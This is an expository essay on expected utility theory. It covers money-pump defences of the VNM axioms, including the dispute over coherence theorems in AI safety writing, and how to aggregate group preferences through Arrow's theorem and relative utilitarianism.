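In 1926 Frank Ramsey had the basic idea of inferring a person's probabilities from his preferences. Suppose the tea drinker, whose utilities are 1 for tea, 0.7 for coffee and 0 for milk, doesn't care about the weather itself. He finds a guaranteed cup of coffee exactly as good as a promise of tea if it rains tomorrow and milk if it doesn't. If he ranks the promise by its expected utility, his probability for rain must be 0.7.

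In this example we already had the utilities, from lotteries with known chances. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) does not assume known chances. It starts with consequences and states of the world, which describe whatever the agent is uncertain about. An act assigns a consequence to every state, and the agent has preferences among acts. If these preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, we can assign a probability to each event and a utility to each consequence so that the agent ranks acts by expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation.

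Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event does not happen, the choice between them must not depend on what those consequences are. Fishburn and Wakker retell Savage's informal example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrat would. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win.

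The proof, as Fishburn's survey *Expected utility* describes it, begins with comparisons of likelihood. Someone who would rather receive a prize if it rains than if it snows treats rain as more probable. Under the axioms, these comparisons determine numerical probabilities, which convert each act with finitely many consequences into a lottery. The preferences among these lotteries satisfy the axioms of ordinary expected utility, so the older theorem supplies the utilities. A last step extends the result to the remaining acts. The method needs infinitely many states, because pinning down exact probabilities requires dividing events ever more finely.

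Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann avoided this requirement in 1963 by bringing stated probabilities back in. In their theory, an act gives the agent a lottery in each state. If it rains you might get an even chance of tea or milk, and if it stays dry you get coffee. We can mix two such acts state by state, and then impose the usual axioms on preferences among them. With finitely many states s, the result is a sum,

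V(f) = Σ vₛ(f(s)),

where f(s) is the lottery that act f yields in state s, and each vₛ obeys the expected-utility formula. This does not yet give us probabilities, because the functions vₛ could be unrelated. A further axiom makes the agent rank lotteries in the same way in every state that matters to it. By the uniqueness result, each vₛ is then a positive multiple of one function u, plus a constant. If the multiple is 3 for rain and 1 for dry weather, we divide by the total and get probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4.

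These probabilities depend on the assumption that each consequence is worth the same to the agent in every state. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, so a multiple of 3 could reflect the usefulness of umbrellas as much as a belief that rain is likely. The remedy is again to describe consequences fully, as being dry or wet rather than having an umbrella.

Anscombe and Aumann could apply the older theorem to acts because its proof uses only a few properties of lotteries, as Israel Herstein and John Milnor had shown in 1953. Herstein and Milnor defined a mixture set as any set whose members we can mix in proportions, as long as mixing obeys three rules. Mixing all of x with none of y gives x. The order in which we name the ingredients doesn't matter. Mixing x and y, then mixing the result with more y, gives the same thing as a single mixture of x and y in the right proportions. Lotteries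 form a mixture set, and so do Anscombe and Aumann's acts.

As Denti presents the result, Herstein and Milnor kept completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity, and needed independence only for indifference and equal shares:

if x ∼ y, then ½x + ½z ∼ ½y + ½z.

These conditions hold if and only if some function U represents the preferences and satisfies

U(αx + (1 − α)y) = αU(x) + (1 − α)U(y).

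For lotteries on a finite list of outcomes, this is expected utility. The general theorem doesn't need a best or a worst member of the set. Denti proves it using the stronger independence axiom given earlier. The proof assigns utilities 0 and 1 to two members that the agent is not indifferent between, then applies the best-and-worst argument to every interval of preference that contains both. The scales on any two of these intervals agree where the intervals overlap, because both scales have the same values at those two members and fixing two values makes the scale unique.

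None of these conditions depends on whose preferences they are. Economic policies with uncertain effects on a million people can form a mixture set, just as drinks can. Any ranking of those policies that satisfies the axioms has a function U, whether the ranking belongs to a dictator, a parliament or an outside observer.

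## Why should an agent obey the axioms, and do the reasons bind a group?

The theorem proves that a parliament has a utility function if its ranking of policies satisfies the axioms, but it provides no reason to satisfy them. The usual defence of the axioms is that someone who violates them can end up paying for something they could have had for free, through a series of choices that each follow their preferences. Decision theorists designed this defence for one person who makes every choice and loses the money.

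### Transitivity

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an example set in 1955. A dean has offered you a full professorship at $5,000, but could instead offer an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. You would give up $500 for one step in rank, so you prefer full to associate and associate to assistant. But you would not give up $1,000 for two steps, so you prefer assistant to full. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. You pay three times, to move from full to assistant, from assistant to associate, and from associate back to full. You now have your original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

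You could avoid this by looking ahead. If you made the second trade, you know you would also make the third and end up with the full professorship and less money. You like that less than the assistant professorship, so you stop after one trade, having paid $20 for a contract you prefer to your original one.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer with a scheme that works on people who look ahead. In the dean's office, it would consist of three offers, all announced at the start:

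1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship, or go on.
2. Take the associate professorship, or go on.
3. Choose between the assistant and the full professorship, with no fee.

At the third offer you would choose assistant. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and you would take associate. That makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship less $20 and associate, so you pay the $20. You could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing the first two offers and choosing it at the third. Older schemes of this kind assumed that you would trust yourself to choose sensibly even after a foolish choice. Here each recommended choice ends the series of offers, so the argument doesn't need that assumption.

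This deals with cycles of strict preference, but transitivity also covers indifference. Gustafsson's coffee drinker cares only about taste. He can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so he is indifferent within each pair. But he can taste the difference between one and three, and he prefers three. Gustafsson turns this into a cycle using three gambles on three events, exactly one of which will happen.

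| | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Gamble 2 | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Gamble 3 | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 if the first event happens and equally good otherwise, so he should prefer it. For the same kind of reason, he should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. These preferences form a cycle, so the dean can now exploit him. But comparing gambles event by event is close to assuming independence, and Gustafsson later uses transitivity to defend independence, so the argument may be circular. Gustafsson raises this worry and tries to answer it.

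The best objection is a case in which intransitive preferences look sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device that gives electric shocks. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000 and turns only upwards. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, and each step up earns him $10,000. Every step seems worth taking, but at 1,000 he is in agony and would give up his $10 million to be back at 0. A money pump may convince him that something is wrong with his preferences, but it doesn't help him decide which step to refuse.

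### Independence

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. In the usual modern version, you draw one of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

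Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and prefer D to C, because the chances are nearly equal and D pays far more. But A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where they match C and D exactly. Under expected utility, preferring A to B means that

0.11u($1 million) > 0.10u($5 million) + 0.01u(nothing),

and preferring D to C means the reverse. No utility function allows both. Savage admitted that he had felt the same pull, and he then changed his answer to fit the theory.

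One reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, as we did with Maurice's cowardice. Drawing ticket 1 under B may be worse than drawing it under D, because under B you would regret giving up a certain million. People who would feel this regret then don't violate the axiom. Gustafsson permits distinguishing the outcomes this way only if it is rational to care about the difference.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the preferences as they stand in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her theory, an agent has a utility function and also a function r that describes how much weight it gives to a chance of doing better. The value of a lottery is the utility of its worst outcome, plus each possible improvement in utility multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that improvement. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. Suppose instead that r(p) = p², and that nothing, $1 million and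 $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Then

A = 1
B = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
C = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
D = 0.10² × 2 = 0.02,

which gives Allais's pattern. In ordinary expected utility, aversion to risk can appear only in the utilities of the outcomes. Buchak thinks a rational person may also care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across a gamble, and may give extra weight to the worst.

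The argument from sequential choice is meant to show that such a person loses money because of this. Suppose she holds A, and first learns only whether her ticket is one of 12 to 100. If it is, she gets $1 million. If it isn't, she may keep her $1 million or exchange it for a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. At that point the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, to her, and a certain $1 million is worth 1, so she would take the gamble. Looking ahead, she sees that she is in effect holding B, which is worth only 0.9901 to her, so she will pay a small fee now to remove the later choice. She ends up with $1 million less the fee, when she could have had the whole million by refusing the gamble. Someone who would keep the million at the second stage avoids this loss, but if she also prefers D to C, a similar sequence of choices built from C and D makes her lose money.

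She could avoid the fee by being resolute, planning to refuse the gamble and then sticking to the plan. That conflicts with a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which only the options still open should affect a choice. The principle is plausible when the past choice is a sunk cost, but less obvious when that choice was part of a plan the agent still thinks was best. A defender of Buchak can also accept that caring about risk can lead an agent to pay the fee.

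### Continuity

Gustafsson offers money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, but for continuity he claims only to have almost a money-pump argument. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out the theory that remains when continuity is dropped. In that theory, utilities are lists of numbers in order of priority, like survival and then money for Fishburn's gambler. Such a ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way.

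Nobody can turn this gambler into a money pump, because his preferences are complete, transitive and independent, and he ranks any option with a fee below the same option without one. But money almost never affects his choices, since two real options seldom carry exactly the same risk of death. That makes him unlike most people, but it doesn't show that he is irrational.

### Completeness

Robert Aumann, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, even as a standard for ideal choice. He imagined someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefers the lottery when the chances are swapped, but is unwilling to name an exact break-even point. Our tea drinker answered a similar question with exactly 0.7, but it is hard to see why he had to give an exact answer.

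If you have no preference between two things, you may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. If you are indifferent between an apple and an orange, adding a penny to the apple should make you prefer it. If you can't compare them, which Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, the penny may make no difference. This test can mislead, because someone with complete but intransitive preferences would also fail to respond to the penny. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They suggest that the arguments may pose a problem for rational choice only if the preferences are complete.

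Suppose you have an apple and can't compare it with an orange, even if either comes with a small fee. You might swap the apple for the orange, and then swap the orange for the apple less a penny. Each swap is permissible, and together they lose you a penny. But you could equally well stop at the orange, so this is an unreliable way to take your money. Gustafsson therefore builds a scheme that he thinks forces you to pay:

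1. Keep the apple and pay one penny, or go on.
2. Keep the apple and pay two pennies, or go on.
3. Take the orange, or go on.
4. Choose between the apple and the orange less a penny.

Gustafsson argues that you should avoid a risk with no compensating advantage. At the fourth offer you might choose either option. Going on from the third offer could therefore leave you with the orange less a penny, and could not get you anything you prefer to the orange, so you take the orange. At the second offer, you can't compare the orange with the apple less two pennies, so you might take either. Going on from the first offer could therefore leave you with the apple less two pennies, and could not get you anything you prefer to the apple less one penny. So you pay the penny at the first offer, though you could have had the apple for free.

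*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023), an online post, proposes a defence in which you never choose an option that you think is worse than one you have already turned down. At the fourth offer you have already refused the orange, so you don't take the orange less a penny. At the second you have refused to pay one penny for the apple, so you don't pay two. You can therefore reject the first offer knowing that you will end up with either the apple or the orange, without paying a fee. The policy never requires you to act against your preferences, provided your strict preferences are transitive and you know what offers are coming. It doesn't help the professor, whose three contracts are each worse than one of the others.

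Gustafsson again objects by appealing to Decision-Tree Separability. He thinks the orange you turned down should not affect what you do next, because it is no longer available. His defences of completeness and independence therefore both use a premise that an agent with a memory has a practical reason to reject. His argument for full transitivity also assumes completeness, but the argument against strict cycles does not.

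### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility follows a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have followed. They used the claim to predict how advanced artificial agents will behave. Thornley replies that no theorem proves it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage start from axioms about preferences and don't involve such losses. Dutch book arguments, in which an agent accepts bets that together guarantee a loss, constrain only the agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it shows that the undominated ways of acting on observations are those that maximise expected utility for some suitable probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

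Some critics thought this was a dispute over a name. They would call any result a coherence theorem if it connects avoiding some kind of self-inflicted loss with some kind of consistency. Thornley answered that such theorems exist but can't support the prediction. Another critic tried to supply the missing theorem. He would take money from anyone with cyclic preferences through a series of trades, and where someone had no preference between two options, he would swap them in whichever direction completed a cycle. He relied on the complete class theorem for the rest of the argument. The swap is the weak step, because a person with no preference between two options may still refuse a trade that helps someone take their money.

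A subtler objection is that an agent with a memory and gaps in its preferences will eventually behave as if its preferences were complete, because it sticks to whatever it chose first. It may well look that way to an observer. But the ranking the observer infers would depend on the order in which the offers arrived, so you couldn't predict that ranking from the agent's original preferences alone.

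### A majority that goes in circles

Now suppose our traveller books a holiday with two companions, and they settle each pair of destinations by majority vote.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
| First companion | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Cardiff |
| Second companion | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Bangkok |

Cardiff beats Bangkok by two votes to one, Bangkok beats Amsterdam and Amsterdam beats Cardiff. The group's ranking is not transitive, even though each person's is. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Majority voting still satisfies completeness, if we count a tied vote as indifference. It also satisfies independence when all the members do, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery changes nobody's vote.

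The dean's second scheme works on this group too. The three already have tickets to Cardiff, and a travel agent announces up to three votes. In the first, they can pay $20 each to keep the tickets and stop voting, or go on to the second. In the second, they can choose Bangkok or go on to the third, which is between Amsterdam and Cardiff with no fee. Amsterdam would win the third vote, so the second is effectively between Bangkok and Amsterdam, and Bangkok would win it. The first is therefore between Cardiff with a fee and Bangkok. If $20 matters less to them than the destination, the traveller and the second companion vote to pay. All three are then worse off than if they had kept their tickets for free.

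The professor's loss was a reason to re-examine his preferences. Here nobody has a preference to correct, so the loss is at most a reason to change the voting rule. Whether a member should want that change depends on what they would give up. If the traveller made every decision, the group's choices could never go in a circle, but the first companion would always have to go where the traveller liked. He might be much better off paying $20 now and then. And if the travel agent collected all $60 from the second companion, the other two would lose nothing and have no selfish reason to prevent it from happening again.

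This also affects the case for independence. A group that violates independence, as when it would rather toss a fair coin than favour either of two members, may give something up to restrict its later choices. But the members who bear that loss may not be the ones who gain from the violation. Decision-Tree Separability is also less plausible for a group than for a person. If the companions went to Cardiff last year on the understanding that Amsterdam would come next, their earlier choice is more than a sunk cost, because one of them gave something up in return for a promise.

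Another defence of expected utility is that if an agent repeats the same gamble many times independently, its average gain is very likely to be close to the expected value, by the law of large numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times. This objection seems weaker for a group such as a health service, which treats thousands of similar patients. But the service's average gain is taken over different people, so it has no meaning until we can compare one patient's utility with another's. An insurer that cares only about money doesn't have this problem.

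### Unanimity and its gaps

A group can avoid cycles by using the unanimity ordering, which ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when every member does. This ordering is transitive, because if everyone ranks P at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, then everyone ranks P at least as high as R. It also satisfies independence, because each member's ranking does. But it is not complete, because it leaves two options unranked when one member strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second.

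The traveller's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff were 0, 3/4 and 1, and her original friend's were 1, 1/2 and 0. They disagree about every pair of destinations, so the group ranks no pair, but it can rank Bangkok against some lotteries. A lottery with a chance c of Cardiff, and Amsterdam otherwise, has utility c for her and 1 − c for him. When c is between 1/2 and 3/4, both find Bangkok at least as good as the lottery, so the group prefers Bangkok. Outside that range, one prefers the lottery and the other prefers Bangkok, so the group's ranking has a gap. If the group were indifferent between Bangkok and Amsterdam, adding a free breakfast to the Bangkok trip would make the group prefer it. He would still prefer Amsterdam, so the gap isn't indifference.

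Aumann showed in 1962 that much of utility theory still holds despite such gaps. Under his conditions, there is still a utility function that gives P a higher expected value than Q whenever the agent prefers P. But a higher expected value no longer implies a preference, since the function also ranks pairs that the agent doesn't. The sum of the two friends' utilities is a function of this kind, and so is the sum with her utility counted three times. Both match every preference the friends share. But as before, the first ranks Bangkok higher and the second ranks Cardiff higher, although the group ranks neither above the other.

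A set of utility functions can represent a ranking with gaps, which a single function cannot. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proves that if a ranking of lotteries satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness, some set of VNM utility functions represents it, so that P ranks at least as high as Q exactly when every function in the set gives P at least as much expected utility as Q. For the two friends, the set can consist of her function and his. Adding any weighted average of the two wouldn't change the ranking, because when both friends rank P at least as high as Q, so does every average of their utilities. The unanimity ordering therefore requires no choice of weights, and it leaves unranked only the pairs whose order depends on them.

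A similar result holds when the probabilities are the agent's own. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's theory and obtains a set of expected utilities in which the value of a consequence may vary with the state. To represent the preferences only by pairs of a probability and a utility function, he has to strengthen the axiom that makes values the same in every state.

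One crude way to fill the gaps is to follow the traveller's preferences and consult her friend only when she is indifferent. This ranking is complete, transitive and independent, but it violates continuity. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, so her friend breaks the tie in favour of Bangkok. If we add even a tiny chance of Amsterdam to the Bangkok trip, she prefers the Cardiff lottery and her friend is not consulted. The group has Hausner's kind of utility, with the traveller's preferences in the place of survival and her friend's in the place of money.

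### A committee that nobody can exploit

Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the completeness of an organization's preferences as a question of fact. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a two-member committee whose preferences are incomplete, and argues that it has no need to complete them. The committee is choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni whether or not there are mushrooms, the other wants mushrooms whether or not there is pepperoni, and each can veto any change. They will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both, but they won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni.

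Nobody can pump this committee for money, because each trade it accepts makes at least one member better off and neither worse off. A series of trades therefore can't bring it back to where it started with less money. Yet no utility function over the pizzas describes its choices, since what it chooses depends on what it already has. Wentworth shows that any finite ranking without cycles can come from such a committee if it has enough members. The smallest number of members needed is called the ranking's order dimension, which is two here. He thinks financial markets work the same way. Traders accept exchanges that benefit them but don't spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market's later behaviour depends on who has become rich.

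Wentworth's argument leaves out uncertainty. Dubra and colleagues' theorem covers rankings of lotteries with known probabilities, but it doesn't determine what a committee does when it has no ranking between two options. The veto and the rule of keeping what you have together protect the committee from a series of trades that loses money. If the two friends instead took turns deciding when they disagreed, he might swap their Cardiff tickets for Amsterdam, and she might then pay to swap them back, leaving them with the original tickets and less money. To avoid this, they would need to keep a record of their choices and follow Thornley's policy of never accepting something they both think is worse than an option they turned down.

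The veto also has drawbacks, which may affect some members more than others. If the friends start with tickets to Amsterdam, she is stuck with her worst destination, because it is his best and he has no reason to switch. A committee can also miss changes that all its members want if the only way to reach them includes a step that one member would veto. Wentworth later withdrew his conclusion for this reason. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members could expect to do better by agreeing in advance to fill the gaps in the committee's preferences.

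## Why can the members' utilities not simply be added?

The two friends and the pizza committee left some pairs of options unranked. Ranking options by the sum of the members' utilities would fill these gaps, but the sums depend on numbers that nobody's preferences determine.

Suppose Ann and Bob have to choose between x and y. Ann's VNM utilities are 3 for x and 0 for y, and Bob's are 0 for x and 2 for y, so x has the higher total, 3 to 2. Doubling Bob's utilities is a positive affine transformation, so it doesn't change his choices among any lotteries, but y now has the higher total, 4 to 3.

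Adding 10 to each of Bob's numbers would not have changed which total was larger, because both totals would have risen by 10. Only the unit of each person's scale matters, so to add the utilities of n people, we have to settle n − 1 ratios, each giving the number of one person's units that count as much as one unit of another's. Each ratio is an interpersonal comparison, and the VNM axioms don't supply any.

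### Arrow's theorem with VNM preferences

Perhaps some cleverer rule would give the same answer whatever units we chose. It would have to use nothing except the members' preferences. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked what such rules could look like. He wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another, so he allowed his rules to use only each member's ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their standard form:

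- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings the members have.
- Social ordering: the group's ranking is complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: the group shares any strict preference that all its members share.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

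Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions if there are more than two options. Majority voting breaks the second, as the three travellers found. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking, breaks the last. Suppose there are four candidates, and first to last place earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D, so B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about which of A and B is better.

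A VNM utility function contains more information than a ranking, but Paul Samuelson conjectured that the extra information would not avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, credit Amartya Sen with proving in 1970 that the result still holds when the members have expected-utility preferences, and they cite two papers for stronger versions. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, required the group to have a VNM utility function too. They proved the impossibility for rules that are also continuous, and showed that it fails without continuity. A rule is continuous, roughly, if small changes in the members' preferences don't make the group's preferences jump. The other paper is Hylland (1980), a comment on theirs.

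The extra information in VNM utility doesn't help because it is about where a third option lies between two others, and Arrow's last condition makes us look at only two options at a time. With only two options, we can always put the preferred one at 1 and the other at 0, which gives us no more information than the ranking did.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) restates the conditions for VNM preferences and splits the last one in two. A menu is the set of available options.

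| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Rationality | The group's ranking satisfies the VNM axioms. |
| Strong Pareto | If every member ranks P at least as high as Q, so does the group. If some member also strictly prefers P, so does the group. |
| Anonymity | If members exchange preferences, the group's ranking stays the same. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The ranking of the menu ignores the members' preferences about options outside it. |
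| Menu independence | Removing options from the menu leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. |

Their Proposition 1 is that no rule satisfies all five conditions. It doesn't assume continuity, but it does assume anonymity, which is a stronger condition than having no dictator.

The contradiction is easy to derive for two people, Ann and Bob, and three options, x, y and z. The last two conditions together mean that when Ann and Bob disagree about x and y, the group's ranking of x and y can't depend on their other preferences. By anonymity, it can't depend on who takes which side either. Suppose the group ranks x at least as high as y in such a disagreement. Let Ann rank the options x, y, z and Bob y, z, x. Both prefer y to z, so the group does too, and by transitivity it prefers x to z. Since Ann and Bob disagree about x and z, the group must prefer x to z whenever they disagree about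 that pair. The same argument with y and z exchanged shows that the group also prefers x to y whenever they disagree about x and y. When they disagree about y and z, the group must rank one at least as high as the other. By the same reasoning, the group must prefer that option to x whenever Ann and Bob disagree about the two, which contradicts what we have just shown.

### What the independence condition forbids

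An example in Brandl's *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) shows how severe independence of irrelevant alternatives is. Suppose Ann's utilities for x, y and z are 1, 0 and α, and Bob's are 0, 1 and α. If α is 0.95, z is a compromise that gives each of them nearly everything they want. If α is 0.05, z is almost as bad for each as the other's favourite. The condition requires the group to rank the three options the same way in both cases, because neither Ann's nor Bob's ranking of any pair has changed.

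Peitler and Schlag borrow a grimmer case from Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y, because x gives each of them 1,001 toys and y only 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness, which y would cure. If all we know is how the children rank x and y, x wins four to one. Their preferences among lotteries can show how little a toy matters compared with a life, but only if we also ask about options in which one of the other four children dies. Those options aren't available, so under the condition we must ignore them.

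Arrow later defended the condition by arguing that we can observe people's preferences among available options but not among unavailable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a counterexample from Gerry Mackie. In the American election of 2000, the condition would make the group's ranking of Gore and Bush independent of what voters thought of Nader, even though he was on the ballot and their preferences about him were as observable as any others. A better defence is that rules that break the condition tend to reward voters for misreporting their preferences, as relative utilitarianism does.

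### A unit of money

If we relax the independence condition, we can look for a common scale, the most familiar being money. *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on an online forum, describes the simplest version, in which $0 has utility 0 and $1 has utility 1 for everyone.

Economists do something similar when they add up consumer surplus, the amount each person would pay for a thing beyond its price. The usual defence is that if x has a higher total than y, the people who gain from x could pay the others enough to make everyone better off than under y. If they do pay, everyone prefers x with the payments to y, so the group can choose it unanimously without using the total. If they don't, choosing x for its higher total assumes that the others' losses matter less than the gains.

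Peitler and Schlag show that this decision can depend on which good we use as money. To adapt their proof, suppose Ann would give 3 coins for a loaf of bread, while Bob would give 2 loaves for a coin. Option x gives Ann a loaf, and option y gives Bob 2 coins. Measured in coins, x is worth 3 and y is worth 2. Measured in loaves, x is worth 1 and y is worth 4. Changing from coins to loaves reverses the ranking, as doubling Bob's numbers did. Measuring in money also favours people to whom money matters little, since they will pay more for the same thing.

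In *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) revive a different unit, the economist Francis Edgeworth's "smallest difference a person can notice". If one coffee drinker can taste every extra lump of sugar and another can taste only every second lump, the first drinker's scale has twice as many steps. Counting steps gives us evidence beyond choices among lotteries, but it requires indifference that isn't transitive, which the VNM axioms rule out. It also gives more weight to the person with the finer palate, and it isn't obvious why they should have more say about the coffee.

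### Equal variance

Another approach sets the scale of each person's utilities by how spread out they are. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which is mostly about how to weigh rival moral theories, argues for scaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The aim is to give each person or theory an "equal say". The paper defines this precisely in two ways, and both lead to equal variance under fairly natural assumptions.

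Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing among ten resorts. Ann wants one of them and is indifferent among the other nine. Bob likes five of those nine equally and dislikes the remaining five resorts equally, including Ann's favourite. If we set each person's worst resort at 0 and best at 1 and add the utilities, Ann's favourite ties with each of Bob's. If we first divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 0.3 for Ann and 0.5 for Bob, Ann's favourite beats each of Bob's by 3.3 to 2. The rationale for dividing is that Bob's preferences bear on more of the possible choices, so each of his preferences should count for less.

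But the result depends on how we count the options. Suppose Ann's favourite resort has nine hotels, and we list each one separately even though neither person cares which hotel they stay in. There are now 18 options. Ann's standard deviation rises to 0.5 and Bob's falls to about 0.45, so Bob's favourites win by 2.2 to 2. To avoid this, we would have to say how much each option counts towards the variance. The paper's preferred version uses the probability of facing each set of options, and a group may find it hard to agree on those probabilities.

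### From worst to best

If we set each member's worst option at 0 and best at 1, listing hotels separately has no effect, because only the extremes fix the scale. Adding utilities on this scale is called relative utilitarianism. The proof of the VNM theorem uses the same scale, so one unit is the step from certainty of a member's worst option to certainty of their best, and the sum counts every member's step equally.

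*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) proves that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened set of Arrow's conditions. The main change lets the group's ranking depend on how strong members' preferences are. As Brandl explains, under the weaker independence condition the group ignores only preferences about redundant options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the others is as good for every member. In Brandl's example, the compromise z is redundant only if α is 1/2, because then an even chance of x or y is as good as z for both people. For any other value, the group may take α into account.

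Börgers and Choo reach the same rule by asking how much of Ann's chance of her best option a planner would give up to shift a little probability from Bob's worst option to his best. Their first axiom is that the answer depends only on Ann's and Bob's preferences, so the planner can't give Ann extra weight for being in a minority. The second is that the answer doesn't change when members change their minds about redundant options, which prevents the planner from giving Bob less weight for having bad taste. Adding anonymity makes the rate of exchange one for one. Börgers and Choo present the axioms as a description of what a planner's choices might reveal, and don't claim that a planner ought to satisfy them.

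Sen had objected in 1970 that other scales are just as symmetrical. For instance, we could put each person's worst option at 0 and make their utilities for all the options add up to 1. So symmetry alone doesn't justify the 0-to-1 scale, and the case for it has to rest on axioms like those above.

Relative utilitarianism can also make the group's preferences jump when a member's utilities change only slightly. In an example from Börgers and Choo, one person's utilities for three options are 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and another's are 0, 0.5(1 − ε) and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1. For any positive ε, however small, the group prefers the middle option, and its preferences among lotteries are the same as if the totals were 1, 2 and 1. When ε reaches 0, the group is indifferent among all three. Graciela Chichilnisky proved that no continuous rule for VNM preferences can both treat the members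 alike and respect unanimity, so any other rule that does both will also jump somewhere.

### The worst and best of what?

Peitler and Schlag give two answers, each with a theorem that uses the notion of a comparable option. An option is comparable if each member finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the other options. Every redundant option is comparable, but a comparable option may not be redundant, because the lottery can differ between members.

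Theorem 1 keeps independence of irrelevant alternatives but relaxes menu independence, so that removing an option from the menu must leave the ranking of the others unchanged only if the removed option is comparable to them. The only rule that satisfies these conditions adds utilities scaled from 0 to 1 on the menu. Theorem 2 instead keeps menu independence and lets the group ignore preferences about options outside the menu only if those options are comparable to the rest. The only rule that satisfies these conditions adds utilities scaled from 0 to 1 over every possible option, available or not. Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n members.

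The proof of the first theorem starts from Harsanyi's theorem, by which rationality and Pareto require the group's utility to be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. To find the weights, Peitler and Schlag construct a menu with one option for each member, which that member likes best and everyone else likes least. The members' positions are symmetrical, so the group must be indifferent among these options, which means the weights are equal. Adding or removing comparable options can't make the weights unequal, so Peitler and Schlag can extend the result from this menu to any other.

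The two rules give different results in the kindergarten case. When x and y are the only options, each of the four healthy children gives x a score of 1 and y a score of 0, however little they care about one more toy. Under the first rule, x therefore wins by four to one, and the sick child dies. Under the second rule, the scale also includes the possible deaths of the other four, so losing a toy barely lowers their scores. Option y then scores nearly 5 and x scores 4. Peitler and Schlag recommend the first rule mainly for bargaining, as a rival to Nash's solution, because a fair share there depends on what the parties can achieve. They recommend the second for public policy.

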